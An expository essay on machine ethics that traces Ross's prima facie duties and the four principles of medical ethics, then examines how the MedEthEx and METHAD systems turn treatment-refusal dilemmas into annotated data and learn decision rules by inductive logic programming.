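# Learning ethical principles from prima facie duties in healthcare systems

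## Prima facie duties and the missing rule for their conflicts

Medical ethics gives clinicians several duties, including to respect a patient's choices, to do her good and to keep her from harm. These duties usually favour the same course of action, but they can conflict. Suppose a woman refuses heart surgery that her surgeon thinks she needs. She is an adult with full decision-making capacity, so the law does not let him operate against her will. He still has to choose between accepting her decision as final and trying again to change her mind. Respect for her choice favours accepting it, and concern for her health favours trying again. The most influential account of medical ethics includes both duties but has no fixed rule for which one prevails.

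Since 2006 a few researchers in machine ethics, the field that aims to build ethical reasoning into computers, have tried to recover such rules from examples. They collect dilemmas that ethicists have judged, and a program searches for a principle that reproduces the verdicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) described an early system, MedEthEx, which dealt with the surgeon's dilemma. This work rests on an idea about duty that the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930, though Ross doubted that any such rules existed.

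### Ross's account of duty

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) introduced prima facie duties with the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thought it obvious that the man should break it, and wanted to explain why.

Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, must never be broken to fulfil others, such as relieving distress. On that view the man must keep his appointment, which is hard to believe. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, Ross's main opponents, held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Their theory gives the right answer about the accident, but Ross thought it gave the wrong reason, and he used a numerical example to show this.

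Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, that some other act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing, and that the two acts are otherwise equal in their results. If the only duty is to maximise good, the promise should be broken for the one extra unit. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. A utilitarian can reply that the two acts are never otherwise equal, because keeping promises strengthens general trust (add x to the first total) and breaking them weakens it (subtract y from the second). Ross answered by supposing that the immediate good of breaking the promise is 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is tiny. The net totals are then 1,000 + x for keeping it and 1,000 + x + z for breaking it, so the utilitarian must still recommend breaking it for the sake of z. Utilitarians have further replies, which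 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) discusses at length. The example illustrates Ross's view that a promise counts for something apart from its results but can be outweighed.

Ross holds that the man has two duties, to keep his promise and to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances the second is more of a duty than the first. Each is a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. More exactly, an act is a prima facie duty because it is of some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be the person's actual duty if it were not also of another such kind. Ross compared this with gravitation. A body tends to move towards another body that attracts it, but how it actually moves depends on all the forces on it. Similarly, an act that breaks a promise in order to relieve distress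 tends to be wrong because it breaks the promise and right because it relieves distress, and whether it is actually right depends on its whole nature.

Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", which suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant a real feature of the situation, which remains even when something else outweighs it. Ross observed that a man who breaks a promise in order to relieve distress still feels compunction and recognises that he should make it up to the person he promised. Similarly, a surgeon who accepts a patient's refusal of surgery still has a duty to protect the patient from harm, and he might act on it by keeping the offer open.

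Ross's provisional list in *The Right and the Good* has seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and nonmaleficence (not injuring others). Later in the chapter he brings justice and self-improvement under the general duty to produce good, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts five. He ranked the duties only roughly. Nonmaleficence is generally more binding than beneficence, since it is not normally justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, and promises, reparation and gratitude also carry a good deal of weight. Beyond that, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. Ross gave no scale for measuring this balance, and wrote that for comparing the stringency of duties "no general rules can, so far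 as I can see, be laid down". He likened the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is as a whole, which nobody deduces from its particular beauties and defects.

Ross thought that people learn moral principles from cases. Someone sees that it is prima facie right to keep one promise, then another, and eventually sees that this holds for any promise, much as a child learns from pairs of matches that two and two make four. But Ross thought people could learn only the separate duties this way. What a person ought to do when duties conflict remains a matter of "probable opinion", because every act has many morally relevant features and nobody can dismiss any of them in advance. MedEthEx and its successors depend on inferring a general principle for conflicts from verdicts about particular ones. This contradicts Ross less than it seems to, because his claim was about duty in general. A rule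 might well exist for one narrow type of dilemma, with a handful of duties and two possible actions, even if no rule covers the whole of life.

Critics have thought the lack of a rule for conflicts between duties more serious than Ross did. The political philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that rational discussion comes to an end without a reasonable way to weigh plural principles against one another, and that a view without one is "half a conception". Ross had already answered that his opponents were no better off, because anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also relies on an opinion about which is the greater good. This is a fair reply to Moore, but it doesn't help a surgeon decide what to do when duties conflict.

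### The four principles of medical ethics

The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four prima facie principles for medicine, an approach called principlism, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's welfare, and nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm her. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs, whereas Ross used the word for happiness in proportion to merit. The fourth principle, respect for autonomy, is not a separate duty on Ross's list. Anderson and colleagues connect it with medicine's move away from paternalism and towards a more active role for patients. Annoni (2026), in *Toward a Global Bioethics*, still counts principlism among the most influential frameworks in bioethics but questions whether it can serve as a shared basis across cultures.

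Autonomy needs the closest definition, since the surgeon's dilemma turns on it. Beauchamp and Childress define an autonomous choice rather than an autonomous person. As Walker, in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, sets out their view, a normal chooser makes an autonomous choice when she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of external or internal influences that determine what she does. A woman who manages her life perfectly well can still sign a consent form that she has not read, and her signature is then not an autonomous choice. (Walker thinks this focus misguided, and would have medical ethics respect autonomous persons rather than their separate actions.)

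Anderson and colleagues give a more clinical version. The patient must understand her medical situation and what will probably happen without treatment. She must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears and values that are likely to change with time. They leave out intention, which probably makes little difference when a patient has plainly said no. The word "sufficiently" matters more. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, likewise treat autonomous action as a matter of degree and have a separate category for "substantially autonomous" actions. So the heart patient can be competent and still fall short of a fully autonomous decision, for instance because she believes that one patient in five dies in the operation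 when the true figure is one in a hundred. That possibility gives the surgeon a reason to go back to her.

The list of principles does not specify how strong a reason each one gives. According to a chapter in *Leading Works in Health Law and Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress insist that no principle inherently outranks the others, and that the principle that decides one case may give way in another. Many readers have nonetheless assumed that respect for autonomy comes first. An advocate of the approach, writing for doctors in the BMJ article *Medical ethics*, grants that the four principles "do not provide ordered rules".

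Principlism handles conflicts between principles through specification and balancing instead of a ranking. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (Shea, 2020) defines specification as adding specific content to a general principle, and balancing as determining the relative weight of conflicting principles. A hospital might specify respect for autonomy with a rule that staff accept a patient's refusal once a senior doctor has explained the risks and the patient has had a day to think. This rule removes the conflict in the cases it covers. In other cases, the surgeon has to balance the principles, asking how much harm the patient faces and how far her refusal is really her own.

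Specification and balancing both leave much to judgement. According to Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, specification spread through bioethics because general principles are indeterminate and balancing has its limits. Specification faces its own challenge from the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no set of rules can capture in advance everything that morality requires. Shea objects that nobody can specify or balance principles without some view of what is good and bad for human beings, and that principlism lacks one. Balancing is close to the weighing that Ross described, and it also lacks a rule for setting the weights. Ethicists do have a stock of particular cases in which they have done the balancing and agree on the result.

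### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium as a way of getting from such cases to principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and without a personal stake in the answer. Rawls also allowed them to discard judgements made with hesitation. They then look for principles that account for the remaining judgements and extend to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other until the two fit.

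For refusals of treatment, the procedure might begin with clear cases in which well-informed adults turned down an operation and everybody agrees that the doctors were right to accept their decision. These cases suggest the principle that doctors should accept every refusal by a competent adult. The patient who has the wrong figure for the risk of dying is a new case, and most people would probably judge that her surgeon should correct the figure. The method then allows them either to add a condition about understanding to the principle or, if they find the original principle attractive enough, to give up the judgement and conclude that respect for competent adults includes leaving them to their mistakes.

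Reflective equilibrium has a narrow and a wide version, which differ in how freely the judgements may change. In the narrow version, people fit principles to the judgements they started with and make only minor corrections. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, they also consider a broad range of rival principles and the arguments for them, and they may have to give up any starting judgement, including their firmest convictions, which are only "provisional fixed points".

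### Why a machine might carry it out

Before MedEthEx, its builders programmed a theory that is much easier to compute: hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure for everyone affected. A user of their program, Jeremy, estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, which the program scored from +2 to −2, and how likely that was, which it scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the products. An action that is somewhat likely to please one person greatly (0.5 × 2) and very likely to displease another a little (0.8 × −1) scores 0.2. Most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit, for example, killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

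Anderson and colleagues find Ross's duties plausible, but they want an ethical theory to be consistent, cover every dilemma, be usable in practice and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argue that a list of duties can fail on all four counts if only intuition settles conflicts between them. The charge of inconsistency seems unfair to Ross, since a prima facie duty is only one consideration in judging an act, not a verdict on it. Their worry about practice is better founded, because someone who settles every conflict by intuition can rationalise whatever she already wanted to do by calling the convenient duty the weightiest. Relying on intuition also leaves a programmer with no procedure to give a machine.

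The researchers saw reflective equilibrium as a way to supply the missing rule. They find or construct dilemmas in which the duties conflict and ethicists agree on the answer. A learning program abstracts a general principle from those cases, and the researchers test it on further cases and refine it wherever it differs from the ethicists' intuitions. Abstracting the principle is an ordinary problem of learning from examples, and if the program writes the principle in logical form, a computer can check it for consistency across all the cases.

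Medicine was a convenient place to try this because it has four duties rather than Ross's seven, health workers usually know the facts that a judgement requires, and, in the team's view, biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do. A competent patient's refusal of treatment is an especially settled matter. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out that the law protects it as a right and that many other clinical dilemmas are far more controversial. They nevertheless chose principlism for their own system, METHAD, because it offers the same decision factors across many types of case and a programmer can turn those factors into numbers.

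In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have simply built it to behave acceptably, as with cash machines and autopilots. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them. Moor later wrote in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that such an agent acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A program that has learned a principle for refusals and applies it to a new patient is an attempt at an explicit agent, although MedEthEx only advises and leaves the decision to a human.

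The method resembles Rawls's less closely than its builders suggest. In wide reflective equilibrium, a good principle can overturn a judgement, whereas a learning program treats the ethicists' verdicts as fixed and adjusts only the principle. The researchers could reconsider a verdict, but the program cannot suggest this, which makes its procedure closer to narrow reflective equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that their system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree on the answers to particular dilemmas. Rawls set hesitant judgements aside too, but this is a bigger problem for a program meant to give advice, because a surgeon is most likely to ask about the refusals on which ethicists are still divided.

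## How an ethical dilemma is turned into data

MedEthEx and METHAD both learn from annotated cases. Each case records a dilemma as values for its ethically relevant features, together with ethicists' verdict on what should happen. In machine learning, this verdict is called the label, and the system learns to reproduce it.

Researchers decide which features of a case count, an annotator reads the story and assigns values to them, and an ethicist gives the verdict. In MedEthEx, one expert can do the last two jobs. A training program prompts her to describe each possible action, estimate how far it satisfies or violates each duty, and then say which action is right. This is convenient, but her opinion about the right action could easily affect how serious she thinks the harm is. Once the system is in use, a clinician enters the values for a new patient and the program produces the verdict.

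### Duty levels in MedEthEx

MedEthEx deals only with the surgeon's dilemma, in which a health worker can either accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change her mind. For each duty, the annotator gives each action a duty level, a number from −2 to +2 that measures how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. Anderson and colleagues define the levels as follows.

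| Level | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient | It will probably improve her quality of life a great deal | The worker follows her wishes and thinks her decision fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve her quality of life somewhat | The worker follows her wishes but thinks her decision less than fully autonomous |
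| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve her quality of life | (no such case) |
| −1 | It will probably cause some avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved her quality of life somewhat | The worker tries again to change her mind |
| −2 | It will probably cause severe avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved her quality of life a great deal | (no such case) |

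Respect for autonomy takes only three values because this dilemma always involves autonomy but never involves forcing treatment on anyone. Trying again can prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it can bring no benefit, some benefit or a large one. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, so there are only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

In one of the team's cases, a man whose long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The verdict is to accept his refusal because he has made a fully autonomous decision about his own body.

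Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of a harm, its duration and the number of people affected into one number, without giving a formula. An annotator has to decide whether an hour of agony is worse than a month of mild pain. Trying again is also scored as preventing severe harm, although it prevents nothing unless the patient changes his mind, and a man with lifelong convictions probably won't. Every attempt at persuasion scores −1 on autonomy, whether the surgeon corrects a factual mistake in two minutes or lectures the patient every morning for a week. Correcting a mistake arguably helps a patient to choose autonomously, but the scale can't record this.

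### The question interface

A clinician who wants advice answers questions in MedEthEx's interface, and the program derives the duty levels from her answers, so she does not have to choose the numbers herself. Each duty has its own finite-state automaton, which here is essentially a flow chart. Her answer to each question determines the next one, and every path ends in either a duty level or a request for more information.

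For autonomy, the clinician answers questions about the three conditions for a fully autonomous decision, in this order: sufficient understanding, freedom from external constraints, and freedom from internal constraints. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it meets all three conditions and +1 if it fails any of them.

Having the program question the clinician has advantages, such as reminding a surgeon to find out whether his patient can afford the operation. Anderson and colleagues also see an advisory system as a way round the general AI problem of obtaining the necessary data, because the program can ask its users for it. But the clinician still has to decide how much understanding is sufficient, whether a fear is irrational and whether the patient's values are likely to change. A surgeon who thinks a refusal is foolish will be tempted to call the fear behind it irrational, and that answer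 favours the conclusion he started with.

### METHAD's twenty inputs

METHAD addresses a different question, whether a medical intervention should go ahead. It covers many types of case, including consent by minors, requests for futile treatment and decisions at the end of life, so it needs more information. Meier and colleagues chose twenty variables that usually matter to clinical ethics committees, the panels that advise hospitals on difficult cases. They thought too many questions would overburden users and too few would produce only generic advice. Users enter these variables as numbers, whereas a chatbot takes a description in prose (Meier, 2026, *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*). Staff can enter the values alone or with the patient.

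The first questions cover the patient's present health, the baseline for judging the effects of treatment. METHAD also records what would probably happen to her without the intervention, because an extra month of life might be a small gain for one patient and an excellent result for another.

For beneficence, the user enters how much the intervention might improve the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. Quality of life is partly subjective, so the user can choose a standard questionnaire that suits the illness and enter the total score. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better quality of life. Some treatments, such as dialysis, require this choice because they prolong life but lower its quality. For nonmaleficence, the user enters the size and likelihood of any losses in life expectancy or quality of life, and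 how willing the patient is to take the risk.

For autonomy, METHAD uses the patient's age and decision-making capacity. Doctors assess whether she can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the medical consequences and reason about the options, and they usually conclude that she either has capacity or lacks it. METHAD adds two intermediate grades, moderately and marginally capable, because patients without full capacity can often still express preferences. Meier and colleagues call this addition experimental. If the patient's capacity is impaired, the user rates how well any advance directive (instructions she wrote while still competent) applies to the present decision. If no directive applies, the user rates how well a surrogate, usually a close relative, knows what she would have wanted. When nobody knows her wishes, METHAD should rely on beneficence and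 nonmaleficence alone.

### One patient in both systems

The woman who refuses heart surgery because she overestimates its risk shows how much the two schemes differ. Suppose that the operation would relieve her breathlessness, and that without it she will probably die within a few years.

| Fact about the patient | In MedEthEx | In METHAD |
|---|---|---|
| She will probably die early without surgery | Nonmaleficence: +2 for trying again, −2 for accepting | Beneficence: size and likelihood of the gain in life expectancy |
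| Surgery would relieve her breathlessness | Beneficence: +1 for trying again, −1 for accepting | Beneficence: size and likelihood of the gain in quality of life |
| One patient in a hundred dies in surgery | No value of its own | Nonmaleficence: size and likelihood of the loss, and her willingness to take the risk |
| She is a competent adult | Assumed in every case | Full capacity and adult age |
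| She believes that one patient in five dies | Autonomy: +1 for accepting, where a fully autonomous refusal would give +2 | No obvious place |

MedEthEx records that the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous, but not why. The same six numbers would represent a woman whose husband is pressing her to refuse, or one who cannot pay for the operation. The advice in all three cases is to "try again", although the surgeon ought to give the first patient the correct figure, see the second without her husband and help the third find the money.

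METHAD keeps much more of the medical detail, but its inputs barely capture her mistake. The closest input that Meier and colleagues describe is capacity, which includes understanding the relevant information. If the surgeon rates her as fully capable, the data will not record her mistake. If he rates her as only moderately capable because of it, METHAD should give her refusal less weight, which counts in favour of operating against her wishes. She needs to be told the right figure, but METHAD cannot recommend another conversation because it only advises for or against the intervention.

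The two systems also use "nonmaleficence" differently. In MedEthEx it includes preventing harm, so the danger from her heart disease comes under this duty. In METHAD it concerns harm the treatment might do, and reducing the danger from her disease counts as a possible benefit of treatment. So a finding about the relative weight of the two duties in one system would not apply to the other.

### The omission of justice

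Neither system includes the fourth principle, justice. Anderson and colleagues considered refusals of treatment to involve only the other three duties. They hoped to add justice later and to find out whether bioethicists agree about it enough for a program to learn a principle from their judgments.

Meier and colleagues considered including justice but decided against it, because there is no consensus on what a fair distribution of medical resources would be. Libertarians emphasise individual freedom, egalitarians equal access, utilitarians the greatest total well-being, and communitarians the welfare of the community. National health systems differ along similar lines. The British National Health Service tries to get the most health from its budget and makes care available to everyone, whereas the United States has traditionally left people to protect their own health. Even if everyone agreed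 on a theory, there would be several ways to calculate fairness. METHAD therefore evaluates each patient's case separately, and its users must decide questions such as whether a treatment costs too much.

Meier and colleagues think distributive justice has little relevance to most discussions of individual cases. That seems right for the heart patient, whose refusal takes nothing from anyone else. It is less convincing for futile treatment, the subject of nine of METHAD's 69 cases, because a patient who cannot benefit from an intensive care bed may be keeping it from one who can.

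Other people can matter to a case even when resources are plentiful. Meier discusses a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section despite the risk to herself and her baby. MedEthEx defines harm and benefit only for the patient, so an annotator who followed its definitions strictly would leave out the risk to the baby, which is the main reason this refusal is harder than the heart patient's.

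### Where the labels come from

For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues took their verdicts from the project's own ethicist and from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote a 1989 book about making decisions for others. They state that the ethicist's views reflect a general consensus but give no separate evidence. Such a consensus is easy to believe in the case of the man who refused the antibiotic, but harder to accept without evidence for less familiar refusals.

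Meier and colleagues considered three sources of labels for METHAD: court judgments, surveys of the public and the decisions of clinical ethics committees. They rejected court judgments because judges rely on factors that have no bearing on medical ethics, and because what is legal is not always ethical. Surveys seemed unsuitable because each clinical case contains too much detail for a questionnaire. They chose committee decisions because the program is meant to reproduce the advice that such committees typically give, though they do not claim that these decisions are objectively correct.

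Meier and colleagues collected cases from seven published books rather than from their own hospital's committee records, to reduce the influence of any one region. The books often suggested a solution. When a book didn't, the ethics team at their institute decided which verdict a committee would most likely reach. The paper doesn't report how many of the labels came from the team. The labels also mix the books' opinions about what ought to happen with the team's predictions of what a committee would recommend. An ethicist who believes committees give in too easily to a patient's family could still predict that they would.

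The team then enlarged the collection by copying cases and changing one value at a time, which helps the program detect which inputs matter. No textbook contains verdicts on these copies, so the team must have chosen their labels too. The team also added more variations in which autonomy decides the outcome because, according to Meier, the original data contained too few cases of competent patients refusing very beneficial treatment for METHAD to learn that such a refusal is decisive. Meier, Hein and colleagues aptly call the label in their examples a "human-specified solution" on the project's website, *METHAD*.

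A single label can also hide that more than one answer is acceptable. *METHAD*, a page from IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work, describes test cases with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". Even if a committee could reasonably continue a treatment or stop it, the label has to be one number. METHAD's scale from 0 to 1 helps a little, because 0.6 can express weak support, but it could also mean that both options are permissible or that the ethicists were unsure.

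### How much the levels decide in advance

Two of MedEthEx's cases show how much moral judgement goes into setting the levels. In one, a patient has a virus that will run its course, and he refuses a medicine that would ease some of his symptoms because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The verdict is to accept his refusal. In the other, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more relatively pain-free months, because he has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer. The verdict is to try again to change his mind.

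Anderson and colleagues give the two cases the same levels for beneficence and autonomy. The cases differ only in nonmaleficence, where trying again scores 0 for the patient with the virus and +1 for the patient with cancer. But an annotator could reasonably regard untreated symptoms as "some harm" that the medicine would have prevented. She would then give the patient with the virus +1 too, and the two cases would have identical levels but opposite verdicts. No rule based on these levels could reproduce both verdicts. The learning program can find a rule only because somebody has already decided that the symptoms are a missed benefit and the earlier death is a harm.

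The man who refused the antibiotic likewise scores +2 for autonomy, because the team regards his religious belief as his own. An annotator who suspected that his congregation had pressured him would give the refusal +1, and the rule MedEthEx later learned would then favour trying again to change his mind. Most of the ethical difficulty lies in deciding whether the belief is really his, and the annotator has to do that before the program starts.

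This objection to the method is not decisive. Anyone who reasons about a case has to describe it first, and describing it in numbers makes the description easier to challenge. Two ethicists who disagree about the antibiotic might find that they accept the same principle and disagree only about the congregation. The program also still has to learn how much harm justifies challenging a decision that is less than fully autonomous. But it only gets from the levels to the verdict, and assigning the levels is often harder.

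METHAD is somewhat less open to this criticism, because many of its inputs are medical estimates. A doctor can estimate a gain in life expectancy without a view on whether to treat, and the program has to learn how much that gain matters. The patient's capacity, the relevance of an advance directive and the surrogate's knowledge of the patient require more interpretation, and these are the inputs that determine whose wishes count.

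### Agreement between annotators

Since a difference of one point can reverse a verdict, it matters whether two annotators would assign the same levels to the same case. Researchers can test this by having several people annotate the cases independently and measuring how often they agree. Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Meier and colleagues report such a test, for the levels or the verdicts. Without one, a program's accuracy is hard to interpret. Matching the ethicists on three out of four cases would be poor if another ethicist matched them on nearly all, but respectable if another ethicist also matched them on only three out of four.

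Some indirect evidence comes from *Perception of and attitude toward ethical issues among Korean occupational physicians*, in which Choi, Suh and colleagues (2017) gave eight invented cases to 151 doctors who were specialists or trainees in occupational medicine and asked which of the four principles should guide each decision. In a case about a worker's fitness for a job, 63.6% chose justice and 29.1% chose beneficence. In a case about a pre-employment medical examination, 58.9% chose respect for autonomy and 25.8% chose beneficence. Experience seemed to make some difference in the examination case, where 12.7% of the trainees chose nonmaleficence, compared with 1.3% of the specialists.

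These doctors were not ethicists, and they have obligations to employers as well as to workers, so their cases may be more contentious than an ordinary refusal of treatment. Choi and colleagues also asked about principles, and people who cite different principles may still recommend the same action. Even so, the doctors often disagreed about which duty mattered most, and an annotator for MedEthEx must also assign each duty a number. METHAD has only 69 cases, so two outside ethicists could annotate them all independently, which would show how much the inputs and labels depend on the people who chose them.

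## Learning a rule from five cases in MedEthEx

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules, to find a rule that connects the duty levels an annotator assigns to dilemmas with an ethicist's verdicts on them. In the conference paper *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained the program on five cases, and the resulting rule settles all 18 possible cases of the surgeon's dilemma.

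### How inductive logic programming works

Cropper and Dumančić (2020) introduce the method in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* with a toy problem about who is happy. Alice is a lego builder who enjoys lego, and she is happy. Bob is a lego builder who doesn't enjoy lego, Claire is an estate agent who does, and Dave is an estate agent who doesn't. None of the three is happy. Alice is a positive example, and the others are negative examples. The facts about their jobs and tastes are background knowledge.

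A rule covers an example if the rule and the background knowledge together imply that the person is happy. A complete rule covers every positive example, and a consistent rule covers no negative ones. Many ILP programs search for such a rule from the top down, starting with a rule that is far too general and adding conditions to it. The most general rule here is that everyone is happy. It is complete, but it wrongly covers Bob, Claire and Dave. Adding the condition "enjoys lego" excludes Bob and Dave, and adding "is a lego builder" excludes Claire. The resulting rule, that people are happy if they build lego and enjoy it, is complete and consistent.

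When no single list of conditions covers all the positive examples, the program can learn several lists, called clauses. The rule covers an example if at least one clause does.

Programmers also decide in advance which conditions the program may use. This matters because a small set of examples usually fits many different rules. For instance, "Everyone called Alice is happy" fits these four people perfectly. The only reason the program can't produce this rule is that the programmers haven't allowed it to use names.

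ILP suits ethics partly because agreed verdicts on dilemmas are scarce and it can learn from very few examples, sometimes only one. Anderson and colleagues also chose it because they did not know how the duties relate to one another, for instance whether preferences between actions are transitive, and wanted a form of rule that assumed little. They rejected fixed numerical weights for the duties, which cannot reproduce the verdicts in their training cases. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) mistakenly describes MedEthEx as calculating a weighted sum of duties.

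### What MedEthEx learns

MedEthEx learns the relation supersedes(A1, A2), which is true when action A1 is ethically preferable to action A2. If an ethicist decides that a surgeon should accept a refusal, supersedes(Accept, Try again) is a positive example. Swapping the actions gives a negative example, supersedes(Try again, Accept), so five verdicts yield ten examples.

The rule depends on duty differentials, which are A1's level on each duty minus A2's. Levels run from −2 to +2, so differentials run from −4 to +4, and a positive one means the duty favours A1. In the case of the man whose religion forbids antibiotics, accepting his refusal scores −2 on nonmaleficence and trying again scores +2, so the differential for accepting is −4.

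These are the five training cases, with the differentials calculated for the action that the ethicists preferred:

| Case | Preferred action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of irrational fear | Try again | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| 2. A patient refuses the same antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
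| 3. A patient refuses relief from the symptoms of a virus because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. A patient refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 5. A patient refuses surgery to remove a growth on his face | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The negative examples have the same numbers with the signs reversed.

In the conference paper, the clauses consist of conditions called favors, which come in two forms. One requires a duty to favour A1 by at least R, so the differential must be R or more. The other allows a duty to favour A2, but by no more than R, so the differential must lie between −R and 0. A clause can therefore make A1 preferable when it prevents some harm and is only slightly worse for autonomy.

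### The first two cases

MedEthEx begins with the most general rule possible, that every action supersedes every other. Working through Cases 1 and 2 by hand shows how two verdicts can turn this into something sensible. (Other rules would also fit at each step, and the one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries conditions.)

In Case 1, the frightened patient will probably die without the antibiotic. Trying again scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +1, because his fear makes the decision less than fully autonomous. The starting rule correctly makes trying again preferable to accepting, but it also makes accepting preferable to trying again. One condition is enough to exclude this negative example:

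- A1 supersedes A2 if nonmaleficence favours A1 by at least 1.

The program has learned to prefer whichever action prevents more harm. A condition on beneficence would have worked equally well, because both duties favour the same action in the single case it has been given.

Case 2 differs from Case 1 only in that the religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so accepting it scores +2 on autonomy instead of +1. The ethicists now judge that the refusal should be accepted, but the rule from Case 1 still makes trying again preferable because trying again prevents more harm. The rule also has no clause that makes accepting preferable.

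The program has to correct both errors. It can tighten the existing clause by adding that autonomy may favour A2 by no more than 2. This clause still covers the frightened patient, where autonomy favours accepting by 2, but no longer covers trying again with the religious patient, where autonomy favours accepting by 3. The program also needs a new clause for accepting the religious patient's refusal. The resulting rule is:

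- A1 supersedes A2 if nonmaleficence favours A1 by at least 1 and autonomy favours A2 by no more than 2; or
- A1 supersedes A2 if autonomy favours A1 by at least 3.

To test the rule, suppose a third patient has the same religious beliefs, but the antibiotic would only prevent mild complications. Trying again scores +1, +1 and −1, and accepting scores −1, −1 and +2. The autonomy differential for accepting is 3, so the rule correctly makes accepting preferable. That differential is also too large for any clause to make trying again preferable.

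This is a fairly easy test. If a fully autonomous refusal should stand when the patient will probably die, it should also stand when he risks only mild complications.

### The other three cases and the final rule

The two-clause rule doesn't cover the patient with the virus in Case 3. Neither action prevents any harm, so the clause about harm doesn't apply, and his refusal is less than fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only 2 higher on autonomy. The ethicists would accept his refusal because the medicine would do him so little good, and MedEthEx needs another clause to reach the same verdict.

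The patient with cancer in Case 4 already fits the clause about harm. But the new clause, about accepting refusals when little is at stake, must be narrow enough to exclude his refusal.

Case 5 concerns a man with a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and it has damaged his career and social life. He refuses a simple, safe operation to remove it because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks the refusal stems from depression and that surgery could vastly improve his life. The levels show no harm in leaving the growth alone, so the clause about harm does not cover this case, and the program needs one about benefit.

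In their magazine article, Anderson and colleagues write the final rule as four clauses with a minimum for each duty differential. A1 supersedes A2 if the differentials reach all the minimums in at least one row of this table:

| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Case it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | any | any | 3 | Religious refusal |
| Low stakes | −1 | −3 | −1 | Virus |
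| Harm | 1 | any | −2 | Cancer |
| Large benefit | any | 3 | −2 | Growth on the face |

Each minimum in the low-stakes clause excludes a negative example. Accepting the cancer patient's refusal gives differentials of −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy, so the minimum of −1 for nonmaleficence excludes it. Accepting the refusal of the man with the growth gives −4 on beneficence, below the minimum of −3. Trying again with the patient who has the virus gives −2 on autonomy, below the minimum of −1. The program makes each clause as broad as it can without covering a known negative example. Anderson and colleagues admit that this is "somewhat speculative" and expect to revise a clause if a later case contradicts it.

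They translate the four clauses into English as the rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is less than fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. A surgeon could easily remember this rule and argue with it.

The magazine article came out in the same year as the conference paper but lists only four training cases. It doesn't explain why it omits the frightened patient, but the most likely reason is that his case is redundant, because the harm clause needed for the cancer patient also covers him. If the surgeon should try again when a patient's refusal will lead to some harm and the loss of some benefit, the surgeon should certainly try again when the patient will die.

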